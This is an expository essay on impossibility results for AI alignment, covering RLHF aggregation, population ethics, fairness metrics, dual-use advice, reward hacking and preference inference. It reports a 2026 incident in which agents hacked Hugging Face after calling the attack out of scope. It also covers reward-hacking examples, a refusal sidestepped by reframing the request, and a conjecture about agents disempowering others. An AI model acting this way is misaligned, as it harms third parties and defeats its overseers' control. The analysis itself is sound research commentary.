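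Real disagreement may be less random than Liu and colleagues' model assumes, and a cycle among three nearly equal answers out of hundreds would do little harm. But the top of the ranking can be affected too, because they also find that under their model probably no answer beats every other by a majority. With three labellers, the chance that such an answer exists falls roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of answers.

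Their alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, doesn't need a single ranking. Two models compete to produce the answer people prefer. For the three voters above, this method would give each of A, B and C a third of the time.

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies reward models that score each answer by a weighted sum of a fixed list of numbers describing it. For a broad family of loss functions, including the standard one, such a model can rank B above A even when every annotator prefers A, a failure that cycles can't explain.

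In a version of their example, three answers have the descriptions (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). Two thirds of the annotators weight the two numbers by 1 and 4, so they prefer the answers in the order listed. The rest weight them by −1 and 0 and prefer the reverse order. The best-fitting weights for the whole group are about 0.47 and 0. We then add a near-copy of each answer. The copy of (0, 0) is at (−0.02, 0.01), and the other two copies are lower than their originals by 0.02 in the first number. All the annotators score the copy of (0, 0) at 0.02 and the original at 0, so they unanimously prefer the copy. The fitted weights hardly change, and they give the copy a score slightly below zero. The model gets this comparison wrong because a mistake about two nearly identical answers adds very little to the loss.

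(One set of weights in the published proof is wrong, as Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) note in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, but the error is easy to correct and the theorem stands.)

This impossibility result applies to one way of fitting a model. Ge and colleagues give another method that always respects unanimity. It also reproduces the majority's ranking whenever there is one and a weighted sum can express it. The method starts from the number of majority contests each answer wins, then searches for the closest ranking that a weighted sum can produce. It requires each annotator's preferences to fit a weighted sum, which may not be true of real people.

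A more flexible reward model need not solve the problem. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) show that unanimity can still fail for polynomials of any fixed degree and for small neural networks of any fixed width. They treat written principles as the voters, so a failure means that a less helpful and more toxic answer gets the higher reward. However, they build a special set of answers for each size of model, and for polynomials the number of answers grows with the square of the degree. The theorem therefore doesn't show how often a large model trained on ordinary data makes this mistake.

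Changing the data works better. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity holds for weighted sums if the differences between the compared options cover all directions equally and all have the same length. Majority preferences can still lose, but Hollender and Kraiczy question whether this is a defect. If 51% of people want one thing and 49% want another, a compromise may be preferable to giving the 51% everything.

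Nasipuri and colleagues instead fit a weighted sum while penalising violations of unanimous and majority preferences. On one set of real judgements, this produced about 16% fewer violations than the standard method, a useful improvement that still left most of the violations in place.

Comparisons also leave out how much people care. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the resulting loss by dividing the best achievable average satisfaction by the average that a training method delivers. In their model, each user values each answer between 0 and 1, and a number β determines how reliably users pick the answer they value more. At β = 5, users pick that answer 99% of the time when the two values differ by 1, the maximum, and 62% of the time when they differ by 0.1.

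If each user supplies one comparison, every method has a worst case in which the ratio is at least about β/2, however many users there are. At β = 5, the exact bound is 2.53, so in the worst case users get at most 39% of the satisfaction they could have had. Nash learning comes close to this limit when β is large. The standard method does at least about twice as badly, and its worst-case ratio can grow exponentially with β when developers keep the trained model close to the original, as they usually do. These are worst cases over all possible populations, and typical losses could be much smaller.

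### Comparing populations of different sizes

Knowing how strongly everyone feels would get round Arrow's theorem, but it doesn't help with a group of theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius. They concern how to rank possible populations when we already know how well off everybody in them would be. Eckersley presents two. The simpler one has four conditions, which in his account run roughly as follows:

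- **Quality:** some population of equally and very well-off people is at least as good as any population, however large, whose lives are barely worth living.
- **Dominance addition:** making everyone in a population better off, and adding people whose lives are worth living, doesn't make things worse.
- **Inequality aversion:** given a well-off group, there is some larger number of badly off people such that it would be at least as good for everyone in both groups to have the same welfare, at a chosen level between the two.
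- **Egalitarian dominance:** if two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first is equally well off and better off than anyone in the second, the first is better.

Suppose that 100 is a very high level of welfare, that anything from 1 to 3 is barely worth living, and that the first population below satisfies the quality condition:

| Population | Who is in it |
|---|---|
| P | 10 people at 100 |
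| Q | 10 people at 101 and 990 people at 1 |
| R | 1,000 people at 2 |
| S | 1,000 people at 3 |

Q is no worse than P, because everyone in P gains and the extra people have lives worth living. R is at least as good as Q, because it has the same total welfare, shared equally. (Under the inequality condition, this holds for some number of extra people, so the example may need more than 990.) S is better than R because everyone is better off. So S is better than P. But the quality condition implies that P is at least as good as S, so the four conditions contradict one another.

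People who rank populations by total welfare reject the quality condition, because S has a total of 3,000 and P has 1,000. People who rank by average welfare reject dominance addition, because the average falls from 100 in P to 2 in Q. Both views have defenders, but both have consequences that many people find hard to accept.

### Should an AI system's objective be uncertain?

Eckersley applies these theorems to AI objectives. A reward function ranks all outcomes because it gives each one a number. If it covers populations like these, it must therefore break one of the conditions. Learning the function from people doesn't help if the result is still a complete ranking. He thinks it would be irresponsible to drop one condition outright while there is so little agreement about which one should go. He concludes that the objectives of high-stakes systems should either leave some pairs of outcomes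 unranked or assign probabilities to which outcome is better, instead of ranking everything.

Leaving some pairs unranked gives up completeness, the requirement that any two outcomes can be compared, but doesn't escape the theorem. Suppose a system leaves P and Q unranked but keeps the other three conditions. Then P is at least as good as S, S is better than R, and R is at least as good as Q, so P is better than Q. This contradicts both dominance addition and the assumption that P and Q are unranked.

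Eckersley proves in general that, for any theorem based on a cycle like this one, at least two of the conditions must be "uncertainly satisfied", meaning that the system makes no judgement where the condition requires one. So his proposal gives up completeness and weakens at least two of the ethical conditions. The system could, for instance, leave P unranked against all the others. This breaks the conditions less badly than ranking the populations the wrong way round, but someone who finds the quality condition obvious will still think the system has got P and S wrong.

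If a system assigns probabilities to complete rankings, it must give at least one of the four conditions a 25% or greater chance of being false. This is because every complete ranking breaks at least one condition, so the chances of breaking each must add up to at least 100%. Eckersley proves the corresponding limit for cycles of any length.

A system with gaps in its ranking must still act. Suppose a system planning for a future population treats any switch between unranked options as acceptable. It could switch from S to P, and later from P to Q, although it ranks Q below S. It can avoid this by remembering which options it has turned down, and Eckersley suggests that such systems might need to keep records. He also lists several ways to handle an unranked choice, including doing nothing, asking a person and choosing at random, but concedes that none is ideal.

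Asking a person is often sensible, but the case for it doesn't depend on Arrhenius's theorem. A system with an ordinary numerical objective could also ask whenever its two best options are close or the stakes are high. The theorem gives a reason to expect hard cases in decisions about who will exist and how well off they will be. It matters less for a hospital system that allocates appointments among a fixed list of patients, because that system would never have to compare P with S. Eckersley replies that small decisions involve the same tensions, which is plausible, but his theorem doesn't establish it.

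He ends by conjecturing that powerful agents with certain, open-ended objectives will almost always try to disempower others, and that agents with uncertain objectives won't, unless those others probably threaten a wide range of objectives. The second conjecture seems doubtful to the extent that money, computing power and freedom from interference are useful for almost any objective, since an agent unsure what to aim for would still have a reason to acquire them.

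### Fair predictions

The fairness theorems need much weaker bridging assumptions than the theorems about populations. Suppose a bank, a court or a hospital gives each person a score between 0 and 1 for the risk of some event, such as failing to repay a loan. In 2017 Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan published a theorem about three conditions on such scores when people are divided into two groups. The first condition is that the scores are calibrated, which means that in each group, 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 experience the event, and likewise for every other score. The second is that people who experience the event have the same average score in both groups, and the third is the same requirement for people who don't experience it.

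All three conditions can hold only if the predictions are perfect or the event is equally common in both groups. The proof is short. Let *p* be the share of a group who experience the event (its base rate), *x* the average score of those people, and *y* the average score of everyone else. In a calibrated system, the average score in the group equals the base rate, so:

`p = p·x + (1 − p)·y`

This rearranges to `y = (1 − x)·p/(1 − p)`. If *x* and *y* are the same in both groups but *p* differs, the equation can hold for both only if *x* is 1 and *y* is 0, which means every prediction is certain and correct.

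Alexandra Chouldechova, also in 2017, published a related identity for yes-or-no predictions. Precision is the share of flagged people who experience the event, and the miss rate is the share of people who experience it without being flagged. The false-positive rate, which is the share of the remaining people who are flagged wrongly, is then:

`false-positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − miss rate)`

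Suppose that precision is 0.8 and the miss rate 0.2 in both groups, but the base rates are 50% and 20%:

| For every 100 people | Group with 50% base rate | Group with 20% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Experience the event | 50 | 20 |
| Correctly flagged | 40 | 16 |
| Wrongly flagged | 10 | 4 |
| Don't experience the event | 50 | 80 |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 5% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, and the system misses the same share of cases in both. Yet among people who would not have experienced the event, those in the first group are four times as likely to be flagged as those in the second. The developer could equalise the false-positive rates by wrongly flagging 16 people in the second group instead of 4, but half the flags in that group would then be wrong.

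The identity follows from counting, so it applies equally to a judge, a loan officer and a neural network. It applies to a real system if the base rates differ and the predictions are imperfect. Both conditions are common, though recorded base rates can mislead. If the police watch one neighbourhood more closely than another, arrests will differ even if crime doesn't. The theorem also doesn't establish which kind of equality matters most. That depends partly on the consequences of an error, since a false alarm could lead to a free medical check-up or to prison.

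### Advice that helps attackers and defenders alike

In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) illustrate the trade-off between being helpful and being harmless. They report that Claude Opus 5.5 refused to suggest ways to make a coworker unhappy. When they claimed to fear such treatment from a coworker and asked what to watch out for, it gave them a list that would be just as useful to a bully. They ask whether a cleverer answer could help only the honest user.

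Their main model is a game between a defender and an attacker in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Both know the rules, but neither can necessarily work out the best way to play. An AI with unlimited computing power offers advice. Theorem 2 states that three conditions cannot all hold:

- **Maximal helpfulness:** in every game, the advice is enough for the defender to work out her best strategy.
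- **Non-maximal harmfulness:** in at least one game, the advice is not enough for the attacker to work out his.
- **No situational awareness:** the AI can't tell the two apart, so both receive the same advice and everything needed to understand it.

The proof depends on how closely the two best strategies are related. Suppose a guard can protect one of two doors. She loses 3 if the left door is attacked while unguarded, 1 if the right door is, and nothing if the attacked door is guarded. Her best strategy is to guard the left door with probability three quarters. An attacker who learns this knows that she sometimes guards each door, so his best strategy must make her indifferent between them. If he attacks the left door with probability *q*, then 3*q* = 1 − *q*, and *q* is a quarter. In a game with thousands of possible actions, finding out which actions the best strategies use is hard, but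 an attacker who knows the defender's best strategy only has to solve a set of linear equations.

The theorem covers generic games, which exclude certain coincidental ties. It assumes that the attacker can solve every problem the defender can, as well as every problem in a class called DET, which includes solving such sets of linear equations. The result applies to advice only if the attacker also cannot find his best strategy unaided. That requires DET to be smaller than P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in time bounded by a fixed power of the input's size. Most researchers believe that it is, but nobody has proved it. If the two classes were equal, the attacker would need no help, and the second condition would fail even if the AI said nothing. Mattsson and colleagues show that any two of the conditions can hold together if he does need help.

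This attacker is odd, because ordinary software can quickly find the best strategies in such games. In a second, more realistic version of the theorem, a defender divides guards of different strengths between two targets, and the attacker's best strategy depends on whether the defender can form two equally strong teams. With hundreds of guards whose strengths are large numbers, nobody knows a fast way to find out in every case. But the defender's best strategy uses an equal division if there is one, so it reveals whether one exists. The attacker should then attack one target two thirds of the time instead of half. For this version, the assumption that makes the result interesting implies that P ≠ NP.

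The theorem counts the attacker's knowledge as harm, which is different from damage to the defender. If the guard in the first example follows her best strategy, she loses three quarters of a point on average whatever the attacker does, so telling him his best strategy can't make her worse off than that. The people most at risk from public advice are those who don't read it, because any defender who follows her best strategy is guaranteed a certain result. Advising the attacker only removes the chance that he makes a mistake in her favour.

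The first condition also requires the AI to help in every game. An AI could satisfy the other two by refusing to advise in some of the hard games, and Mattsson and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't make clear how much helpfulness this would sacrifice. The model does show that in each game where the public advice gives the defender her best strategy, it also gives the attacker his.

They measure gains and losses in a different model, where the AI knows a fact that the players don't. Treasure is equally likely to be in either of two places, and each player searches one. A player who finds it alone gets 1 and the other gets 0; otherwise they get ½ each. Without advice, each can expect ½. If the AI privately tells the defender where the treasure is, she always goes to the right place and the attacker does half the time, so she can expect ¾. If it tells both, they both go there and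 get ½ each, so she gains nothing from public advice.

Public advice can still help if the AI chooses carefully what to reveal. Another of their games has four equally likely situations. In two of them, only the defender's action affects the outcome, and in the other two, only the attacker's does. If the AI tells everyone everything, the defender wins the first two and the attacker wins the others, so each averages ½. If the AI identifies the situation only when it is one of the defender's, she wins those two and can expect ½ in the others. Her average rises to ¾, which is as good as with private advice. A real AI would have to find information that only defenders can use. A software patch might qualify if most users install it before attackers can work out which flaw it fixes.

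Helpful advice can even backfire when one side's gain is not simply the other's loss. In Mattsson and colleagues' example, a defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the attacker doesn't know which. He chooses a minor attack, and the defender gets 2. If an AI that wants to help the defender can publicly prove her strength, it will do so whenever she is strong, because the proof deters any attack. But the attacker will then take silence as a sign of weakness and launch a major attack. The defender gets 3 when strong and −10 when weak, an average of −3.5. She would be better off if the AI could commit in advance to saying nothing.

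Mattsson and colleagues use Theorem 2 to consider which condition developers could drop. One option is to give the AI some situational awareness. Developers can vet users before granting access, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done with some of their newest models, or encrypt the advice so that only the defender can read it. The AI could also ask follow-up questions that a real victim could answer more easily than an impostor. These measures work only if imitating a defender is more trouble for an attacker than the advice is worth to him. A patient attacker might also behave well for several conversations first.

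The other option they discuss is to make the advice less exact, so that neither side can work out a perfect strategy. This would give honest users a worse product, and a company that did it alone could lose them to a competitor.

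## Writing down and inferring human values: theorems beside unproved laws

The theorems on voting, populations and fairness concern how to combine people's values once those values are known. A developer first has to find out what even one person values and put it into a form that a machine can use. Several entries in the catalogues imply that nobody can do this, but their logical status varies. In their table, Brcic and Yampolskiy mark the anticodifiability thesis, Goodhart's law and Campbell's law as unproven. They mark the limits on inferring preferences from behaviour and on learning from corrupted rewards as proven.

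### Can anyone write morality down as rules?

According to the anticodifiability thesis, no set of rules people could write down gives the right moral verdict in every case. Its best-known source is the philosopher John McDowell's *Virtue and Reason* (1979). McDowell treats virtue as a form of sensitivity, so that a kind person sees what a situation requires. He argues that however carefully someone wrote a moral code, cases would turn up in which applying it mechanically would strike its own author as wrong.

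The rule "Keep your promises" needs an exception for emergencies, and that exception needs its own exception for promises on which somebody's life depends. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* gives such exceptions to exceptions as the main motivation for particularism, the view that morality does not consist of a true and coherent set of principles.

*Virtue and reason III* (2019), a lecture handout, explains that McDowell also argues from hard cases. Two people may argue about a moral conflict until one of them can only say, "You just don't see it." If moral verdicts followed from principles by deduction, one of them would not have been clever enough to follow the deduction, and the case would not really be hard. So if some cases are really hard, moral reasoning can't consist only of deduction from principles.

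A defender of moral codes can reject this argument, because a question can be very hard for people even when rules settle it. Fermat's last theorem, for example, follows from the axioms of mathematics but took more than 350 years to prove.

Another reply starts from the widely held view that two situations can't differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. If so, for every complete description of a situation, there is a true principle of the form "in a situation exactly like this, do that". True moral principles would then exist, but the list of them would be endless, so a developer couldn't write it down or use it.

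The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* describes a more cautious version of the view. On this version, there may be some moral principles, but good moral judgement doesn't depend on having them, and a perfect judge would need much more than the ability to apply them.

What the thesis implies for AI depends on what counts as a code. If a code is a set of rules that people can write and understand, the thesis is plausible, but it doesn't rule out a neural network that learns moral judgement from examples, much as people do. If any finite program counts as a code, the thesis does rule out such a network, but it also implies that no computer could ever reproduce a good person's judgement. That is hard to reconcile with Brcic and Yampolskiy's working assumption that intelligent behaviour is computable. Nobody has proved either version, so they are right to mark the thesis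 N in their table, and only the second version would make the task impossible for AI in general.

### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. People usually quote a later wording by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, which says that a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. In the same decade as Goodhart, the psychologist Donald Campbell made a similar claim about social statistics, adding that using them to make decisions corrupts the activity they measure as well as the statistics. If a school pays its teachers according to test results, they may stop teaching whatever the test leaves out.

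Goodhart and Campbell generalised from experience. Plenty of evidence supports both laws, and AI researchers have added examples of reward hacking, in which the score is a proxy for what a system's designers want. In one well-known case, a program playing a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting bonus points and never finished the race.

But the laws describe a tendency. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) cites experiments by Alexander Pan and colleagues, who built proxy rewards for nine settings and found reward hacking in five. Großmann cites a 2023 result by Leo Gao and colleagues, in which optimising a proxy harder at first improved performance by the real standard and later reduced it. Nobody can prove or refute Goodhart's law without first specifying the measure, the target and the kind of optimisation.

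### When one reward can stand in for another

Skalse and colleagues did this for reward functions. An agent's policy, its rule for acting, may include some randomness. Write *J*₁(*π*) for the total reward that policy *π* can expect under the first reward function, and *J*₂(*π*) for the total under the second. The two functions are hackable if there are policies *π* and *π*′ that they rank in opposite orders:

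`J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)`

If no such pair of policies exists, the functions are unhackable, which means that switching to a policy that scores higher on one function never lowers the score on the other.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each clean room at 1. If the proxy gives 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms, it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, but the owner prefers the opposite, so the pair is hackable. If the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and ignores only the kitchen, the pair is unhackable, provided the robot either cleans a room or doesn't.

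The same pair of reward functions becomes hackable if the robot can also clean the attic with probability one half and do nothing else. The proxy reward is ½ for this random policy and 0 for cleaning only the kitchen, while the owner values them at ½ and 1.

The main theorem shows that this almost always happens. If an agent may use any policy, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies equally or ranks them exactly as the true reward does. The abstract mentions only the first exception. The theorem assumes a finite number of situations and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current situation and action.

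The proof relies on the fact that a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. Such a sum has the same slope everywhere, like a tilted board. Given two reward functions, some change in these frequencies therefore raises expected reward under one and lowers it under the other, unless both slope in the same direction or one is flat, meaning that it gives every policy the same expected reward.

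Skalse and colleagues prove that the theorem also holds when bad policies are excluded, so that the agent may use only policies within some fixed distance of the best proxy score. For example, the robot might clean the attic and the bedroom for certain, which is worth 2 on the proxy and 2 to the owner. Or it might clean the attic and the kitchen for certain and the bedroom nine times in ten. This second policy scores only 1.9 on the proxy but is worth 2.9 to the owner.

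This result doesn't hold if the agent has only a finite number of policies, as when it never acts at random. There is then always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor a copy of the true ranking, but it may not be useful or easy to find.

Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned reward functions are "almost certainly hackable, and so cannot be safely optimized". The theorem supports the claim that they are hackable, since a learned function is very unlikely to match the true ranking exactly. The claim that they cannot be safely optimized also assumes that training will find the policies on which the two functions disagree, and that the disagreement will be serious. In the example with randomness, the pair is hackable, but a robot that maximises the proxy still cleans two rooms out of three.

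They acknowledge this gap. Their definition also counts policies that do badly by the proxy and very well by the true standard, which training is unlikely to find. For example, an agent learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change along the way. The theorem therefore shows that optimising an imperfect proxy could make things worse, whereas Goodhart's law claims that it tends to.

Laidlaw and colleagues (2024) later used a weaker definition in *Correlated Proxies*, comparing the agent with an existing policy, such as typical human driving. They consider only proxies that correlate with the true reward in the situations that arise under this policy. They call such a proxy hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the existing one. For example, a traffic controller is reward hacking if it scores well on its proxy but makes total commuting time longer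 than it was with human drivers.

This definition allows positive results. Laidlaw and colleagues show that developers can prevent hacking by keeping the new policy close enough to the existing one, where closeness depends on the situations each policy leads to. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) contains a theorem that rules out hacking in this sense for proxies corrected by its feedback method. The guarantee that the agent does no worse on average than the existing policy is useful when that policy is a competent human driver, but it means little when there is no acceptable policy to start from.

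### Good planners and perverse planners

Developers could let an AI system infer a reward function by watching people instead of writing one themselves. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a limit on this kind of inference. They describe a person by a reward function, which captures what she wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour. The planner includes her biases, forgetfulness and false beliefs. In their setup, the observer already knows what she would do in every situation and has to work out both parts from that.

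Suppose that somebody offers her an apple or a slice of cake, and she takes the apple. Here are three explanations:

| What she wants | How she plans |
|---|---|
| Apple 1, cake 0 | Takes whatever she values most |
| Apple 0, cake 1 | Takes whatever she values least |
| Apple 0, cake 0 | Takes the apple whatever she values |

All three explanations predict the same choice. Offering her pears and biscuits as well won't distinguish the first two, because reversing both her values and her way of planning cancels out and leaves every choice the same.

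For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour when given that reward function. The proof takes one line, since a planner can always ignore the reward function and produce the behaviour regardless. This ambiguity is worse than the usual ones in inferring rewards. An observer who doesn't know whether to write a preference as 1 or 10 can still tell what the person prefers, and further observations can resolve some other ambiguities. They can't resolve this one, because it remains even when the observer has already seen all of the person's behaviour.

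The second explanation seems absurd, and a natural response is to prefer simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. They prove two results about this measure, both for a "reasonable" programming language, meaning one that can express a few basic operations briefly.

The first result is that reversing both the planner and the reward function changes the complexity very little, because it only requires adding two minus signs to the program. The second is that some useless explanations, such as the third one in the table, are among the simplest that fit. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the person's behaviour, and these contain little else.

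The premise that the language is reasonable is necessary, because an artificial language could abbreviate the correct explanation to a single character, which would make it the simplest. There is no generally accepted definition of a reasonable language.

The phrase "very little" can also mislead. The usual way of turning simplicity into probability halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit of program, so a ten-bit difference makes one explanation about a thousand times as likely as another. Simplicity might therefore strongly favour the explanation that the woman likes apples over the one that she likes cake and plans perversely. But it could also favour the second, depending on how the programming language handles minus signs, so it is not a sound basis for inferring a person's tastes.

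Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation people would accept is considerably more complex than the useless ones. They argue that an acceptable explanation must contain a great deal of detail about human error, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They add that people have failed to find a simple theory of human rationality in thousands of years. These arguments make the conjecture plausible, but the Y in Brcic and Yampolskiy's table applies only to the proved parts.

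### Assumptions that give an answer

Armstrong and Mindermann write that their result is "no reason for despair", because an observer can add assumptions. In the apple and cake example, the observer need only assume that the woman does better by her own standards than she would by choosing at random. This rules out the perverse planner, who gets 0 when a random choice would average ½. It also rules out the third explanation, in which she values both options equally, so no choice could beat a random one.

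With more options, this assumption leaves many reward functions possible, so researchers usually add others. A common one is that people make mistakes at random but pick better options more often. This fails when mistakes are systematic. If someone eats cake every evening and regrets it every morning, an observer who assumes random mistakes will conclude that she is happy with her diet. Other researchers build in particular biases, such as giving too much weight to the near future, which works if they have chosen the right ones.

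One could also look at how a person reaches her decisions. In an example from the paper, Alice has a strong hand at poker and stays in the game against Bob. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to him, want him to win, and think he will because he seems confident. If Alice were a computer program, an observer who knew what its variables stood for could read the program and see which calculation it used. Since Alice is human, the observer would have to work out what her brain activity represents.

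Armstrong and Mindermann call these assumptions normative because they include a judgement about what counts as a mistake. People constantly make such judgements about one another and often agree, so they must share assumptions beyond a preference for simplicity. The theorem shows that an AI system needs such assumptions too, but it doesn't show that they are hard to provide.

### When the reward signal is wrong

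An agent that receives a reward signal, rather than having to infer what people value, can still be misled, because sensors fail and people who give rewards make mistakes. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, study an agent that moves between states. Each state has a true reward between 0 and 1, but a corruption function may change it before the agent sees it. They measure the agent's regret, which is how much less true reward it gets than an agent that knows the truth and acts as well as possible.

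By the first theorem, if every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, any agent's worst-case regret is at least half the greatest regret any agent could suffer.

One of their examples, a robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower, shows why. Suppose that at each step the robot can stand in the shower, where it observes a reward of 1, or bake a cake, where it observes 0. In one possible world, both readings are correct. In another, both are wrong, because baking is worth 1 and showering is worth 0. The robot sees the same readings in both worlds. If it spends a share *f* of its time in the shower, its regret per step is 1 − *f* in the first world and *f* in the second. Whatever *f* is, at least one of these is ½ or more, which is at least half the greatest possible regret of 1.

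The general proof pairs every world with a mirror image in the same way. The theorem's very strong premise leaves no connection between what the agent observes and what is true. Everitt and colleagues find the result unsurprising and use it as a reason to study cases with some connection.

They then assume that only a few states are corrupt, that the agent can reach every state and stay there, and that many states have high rewards. Two natural kinds of agent can still do badly: one that maximises the observed reward, and one that treats the observed reward as evidence and tries to maximise the true reward. If 100 states might be corrupt and at most two are, each agent can have a long-run regret of 0.99 per step in the worst case. After exploring, each agent settles on a favourite state, which in the worst case is corrupt.

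A better source of information can solve the problem. In the standard setup, the agent learns about a state's reward only while it is in that state, so it has nothing to check a misleading reading against. Everitt and colleagues let it learn about a state from other states, for instance by asking a person in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful. Suppose that at most *q* states give corrupt information, and that the agent can learn about every state either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2*q* different states. They prove that the agent can then learn every true reward, and that the average regret of the second kind of agent falls to zero over time. If at most one state is corrupt, for example, reports from three different states are enough, because at least two of them must be right.

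This works for a faulty sensor in the shower, because the fault affects only reports the agent receives there. It fails when an error affects every report about the same thing. For example, if people everywhere mistake a confident answer for a correct one, asking more people won't help.

The other remedy is to optimise less. An agent can pick at random among all the states with a high observed reward and stay in the one it picks. This is a form of quantilisation, and it helps because the corrupt states are often exactly those that a maximising agent would choose. If *q* of *N* states are corrupt and the other assumptions hold, the right threshold for "high" keeps the long-run regret per step to at most:

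`1 − (1 − √(q/N))²`

This is about 0.06 if one state in a thousand is corrupt, and about 0.53 if one in ten is. Everitt and colleagues also give a version for agents that can't stay in one state, but they say it is unsuitable for practical use.

### What language models add

Current language models often infer correctly what people want from a short, incomplete request. Someone who asks for a restaurant for her parents' anniversary, "nowhere loud", doesn't need to add that it should be open that evening. In 2024, James Strachan and colleagues reported that GPT-4 recognised indirect requests at least as well as people did, and models have improved much since then.

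This success doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because language models start with assumptions. People often write about what somebody wanted and whether they made a mistake, and developers also train the models on human judgements of their answers. Writing is behaviour too, so it would all fit a perverse planner who loves cake and always claims to prefer apples. Training therefore has to favour the ordinary interpretation, and in everyday cases it evidently does. For such cases, the theorem is a much weaker reason for pessimism than it may have seemed in 2017.

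Language models often give moral advice that people find sensible. Because a language model is a finite program, this success also counts against the broader version of the anticodifiability thesis, at least for everyday moral judgements. It doesn't count against the narrower version, because nobody can read the model's parameters as a moral code.

Success is harder to define where people disagree about which choices are mistakes. Researchers test a model's inferences against human judgements, but the judges share many of the assumptions the model learned from human writing. Their agreement with the model shows that it has learned those assumptions, but not that they are correct. If the woman who regrets her evening cake asks for a recipe, an assistant could reasonably infer that she wants cake or that she wants help resisting it.

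Großmann makes a related point about the word "intention", which can refer to an instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence or an outcome the person would have endorsed. A model may infer one of these well and another poorly. Großmann also cites a 2026 paper by Vijay Keswani and colleagues, who argue that an AI system should follow the way a person weighs considerations and not merely predict her choice. Someone who takes the apple for her health and someone who takes it for the taste make the same choice now but may want different things from an assistant that plans their meals.

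An AI system can also change the preferences it is trying to learn. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and infers from their purchases that they like the products. Großmann calls the general problem "performative target shift" and suggests, for example, that widespread use of AI may make people more willing to let it act on its own. Even if a model predicts the resulting preferences perfectly, that doesn't show whether it should have changed them.

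Even a correct inference doesn't guarantee that a system will act on it. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated a 2026 incident in which agents run by OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Großmann, the agents recognised that nobody had intended the attack and took part anyway. One of them described the attack as "outside intended scope", then gave two reasons to continue: the task was impossible, and other agents were doing it.

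An agent may understand what its developers want and still do something else if its training rewarded that. The results on proxies and corrupted rewards concern this gap between knowing and acting, because they are about what training rewards. Better inference could help close the gap, for instance if developers used one model's understanding of their intentions to check the rewards given to another. The checking model's judgement would then be a new proxy, and whether it failed would depend on how closely it matched the developers' intentions and how hard they trained the other model against it.

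## Unpredictability and unexplainability: proofs that turn on undefined terms

Developers who can't be sure that training gave an AI system the right aims would at least like to foresee what it will do, or find out afterwards why it did it. Several entries in the catalogues are arguments that one or the other is impossible. These arguments are short, and each depends on an everyday word, such as "predict" or "explain", with more than one meaning.

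### Predicting a smarter system

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, defines unpredictability as people's inability to "precisely and consistently predict" which specific actions an intelligent system will take, even if they know its final goals. His proof fits in one paragraph:

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. That person could then make the same decisions.
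3. So the person is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, which is a contradiction.

The first two steps depend on what "predict" means. A person can match all the system's decisions only if she foresees every one early enough to act on it. The proof therefore rules out perfect prediction, but not a person who foresees 99 decisions in 100. Yampolskiy accepts this and says that better-than-random prediction remains possible.

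The third step depends on what "smart" means. It assumes that anyone who can make the same decisions as a system is as smart as the system, which is reasonable if she works them out unaided. But suppose that the system always gives the same output for the same input, and that its developers run a copy of it first on every input. They then know each decision in advance without being especially smart. One could answer that the developers and the copy together are as smart as the system. That is true, but the definition compares the system with people, not with people who own a copy of it, so there is no contradiction. (The copy helps less when the system acts in the outside world, because nobody can give it tomorrow's inputs today. That would be just as true of a stupid system.)

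Brcic and Yampolskiy mark the proof as not rigorous and ask in their table how "superhuman" is defined. They also note that the proof doesn't exclude predictions that are imperfect but good enough. Adding the missing premises makes the argument valid, but it then shows little more than that a person who could always find the system's decisions would be as good as the system at finding them.

A club player who could foresee every move of a much stronger chess program could play those moves herself, and would be as strong as the program. Although she can't foresee the moves, she can foresee that she will lose. If the program's rating is 800 points above hers, the standard formula gives her an expected score of about one point in a hundred games. Yampolskiy makes the same observation about Deep Blue's developers, who didn't know which moves it would choose but could predict that it would try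 to win. He also quotes a description of "Vingean uncertainty", named after the writer Vernor Vinge, in which people become less sure of a system's exact actions and surer of the final outcome.

The player may even predict individual moves quite well. Suppose she has a 60% chance of guessing each of the program's moves correctly, independently of the others. Her chance of guessing forty in a row is about one in 750 million. She fails the standard of precise and consistent prediction even though she is right more often than not.

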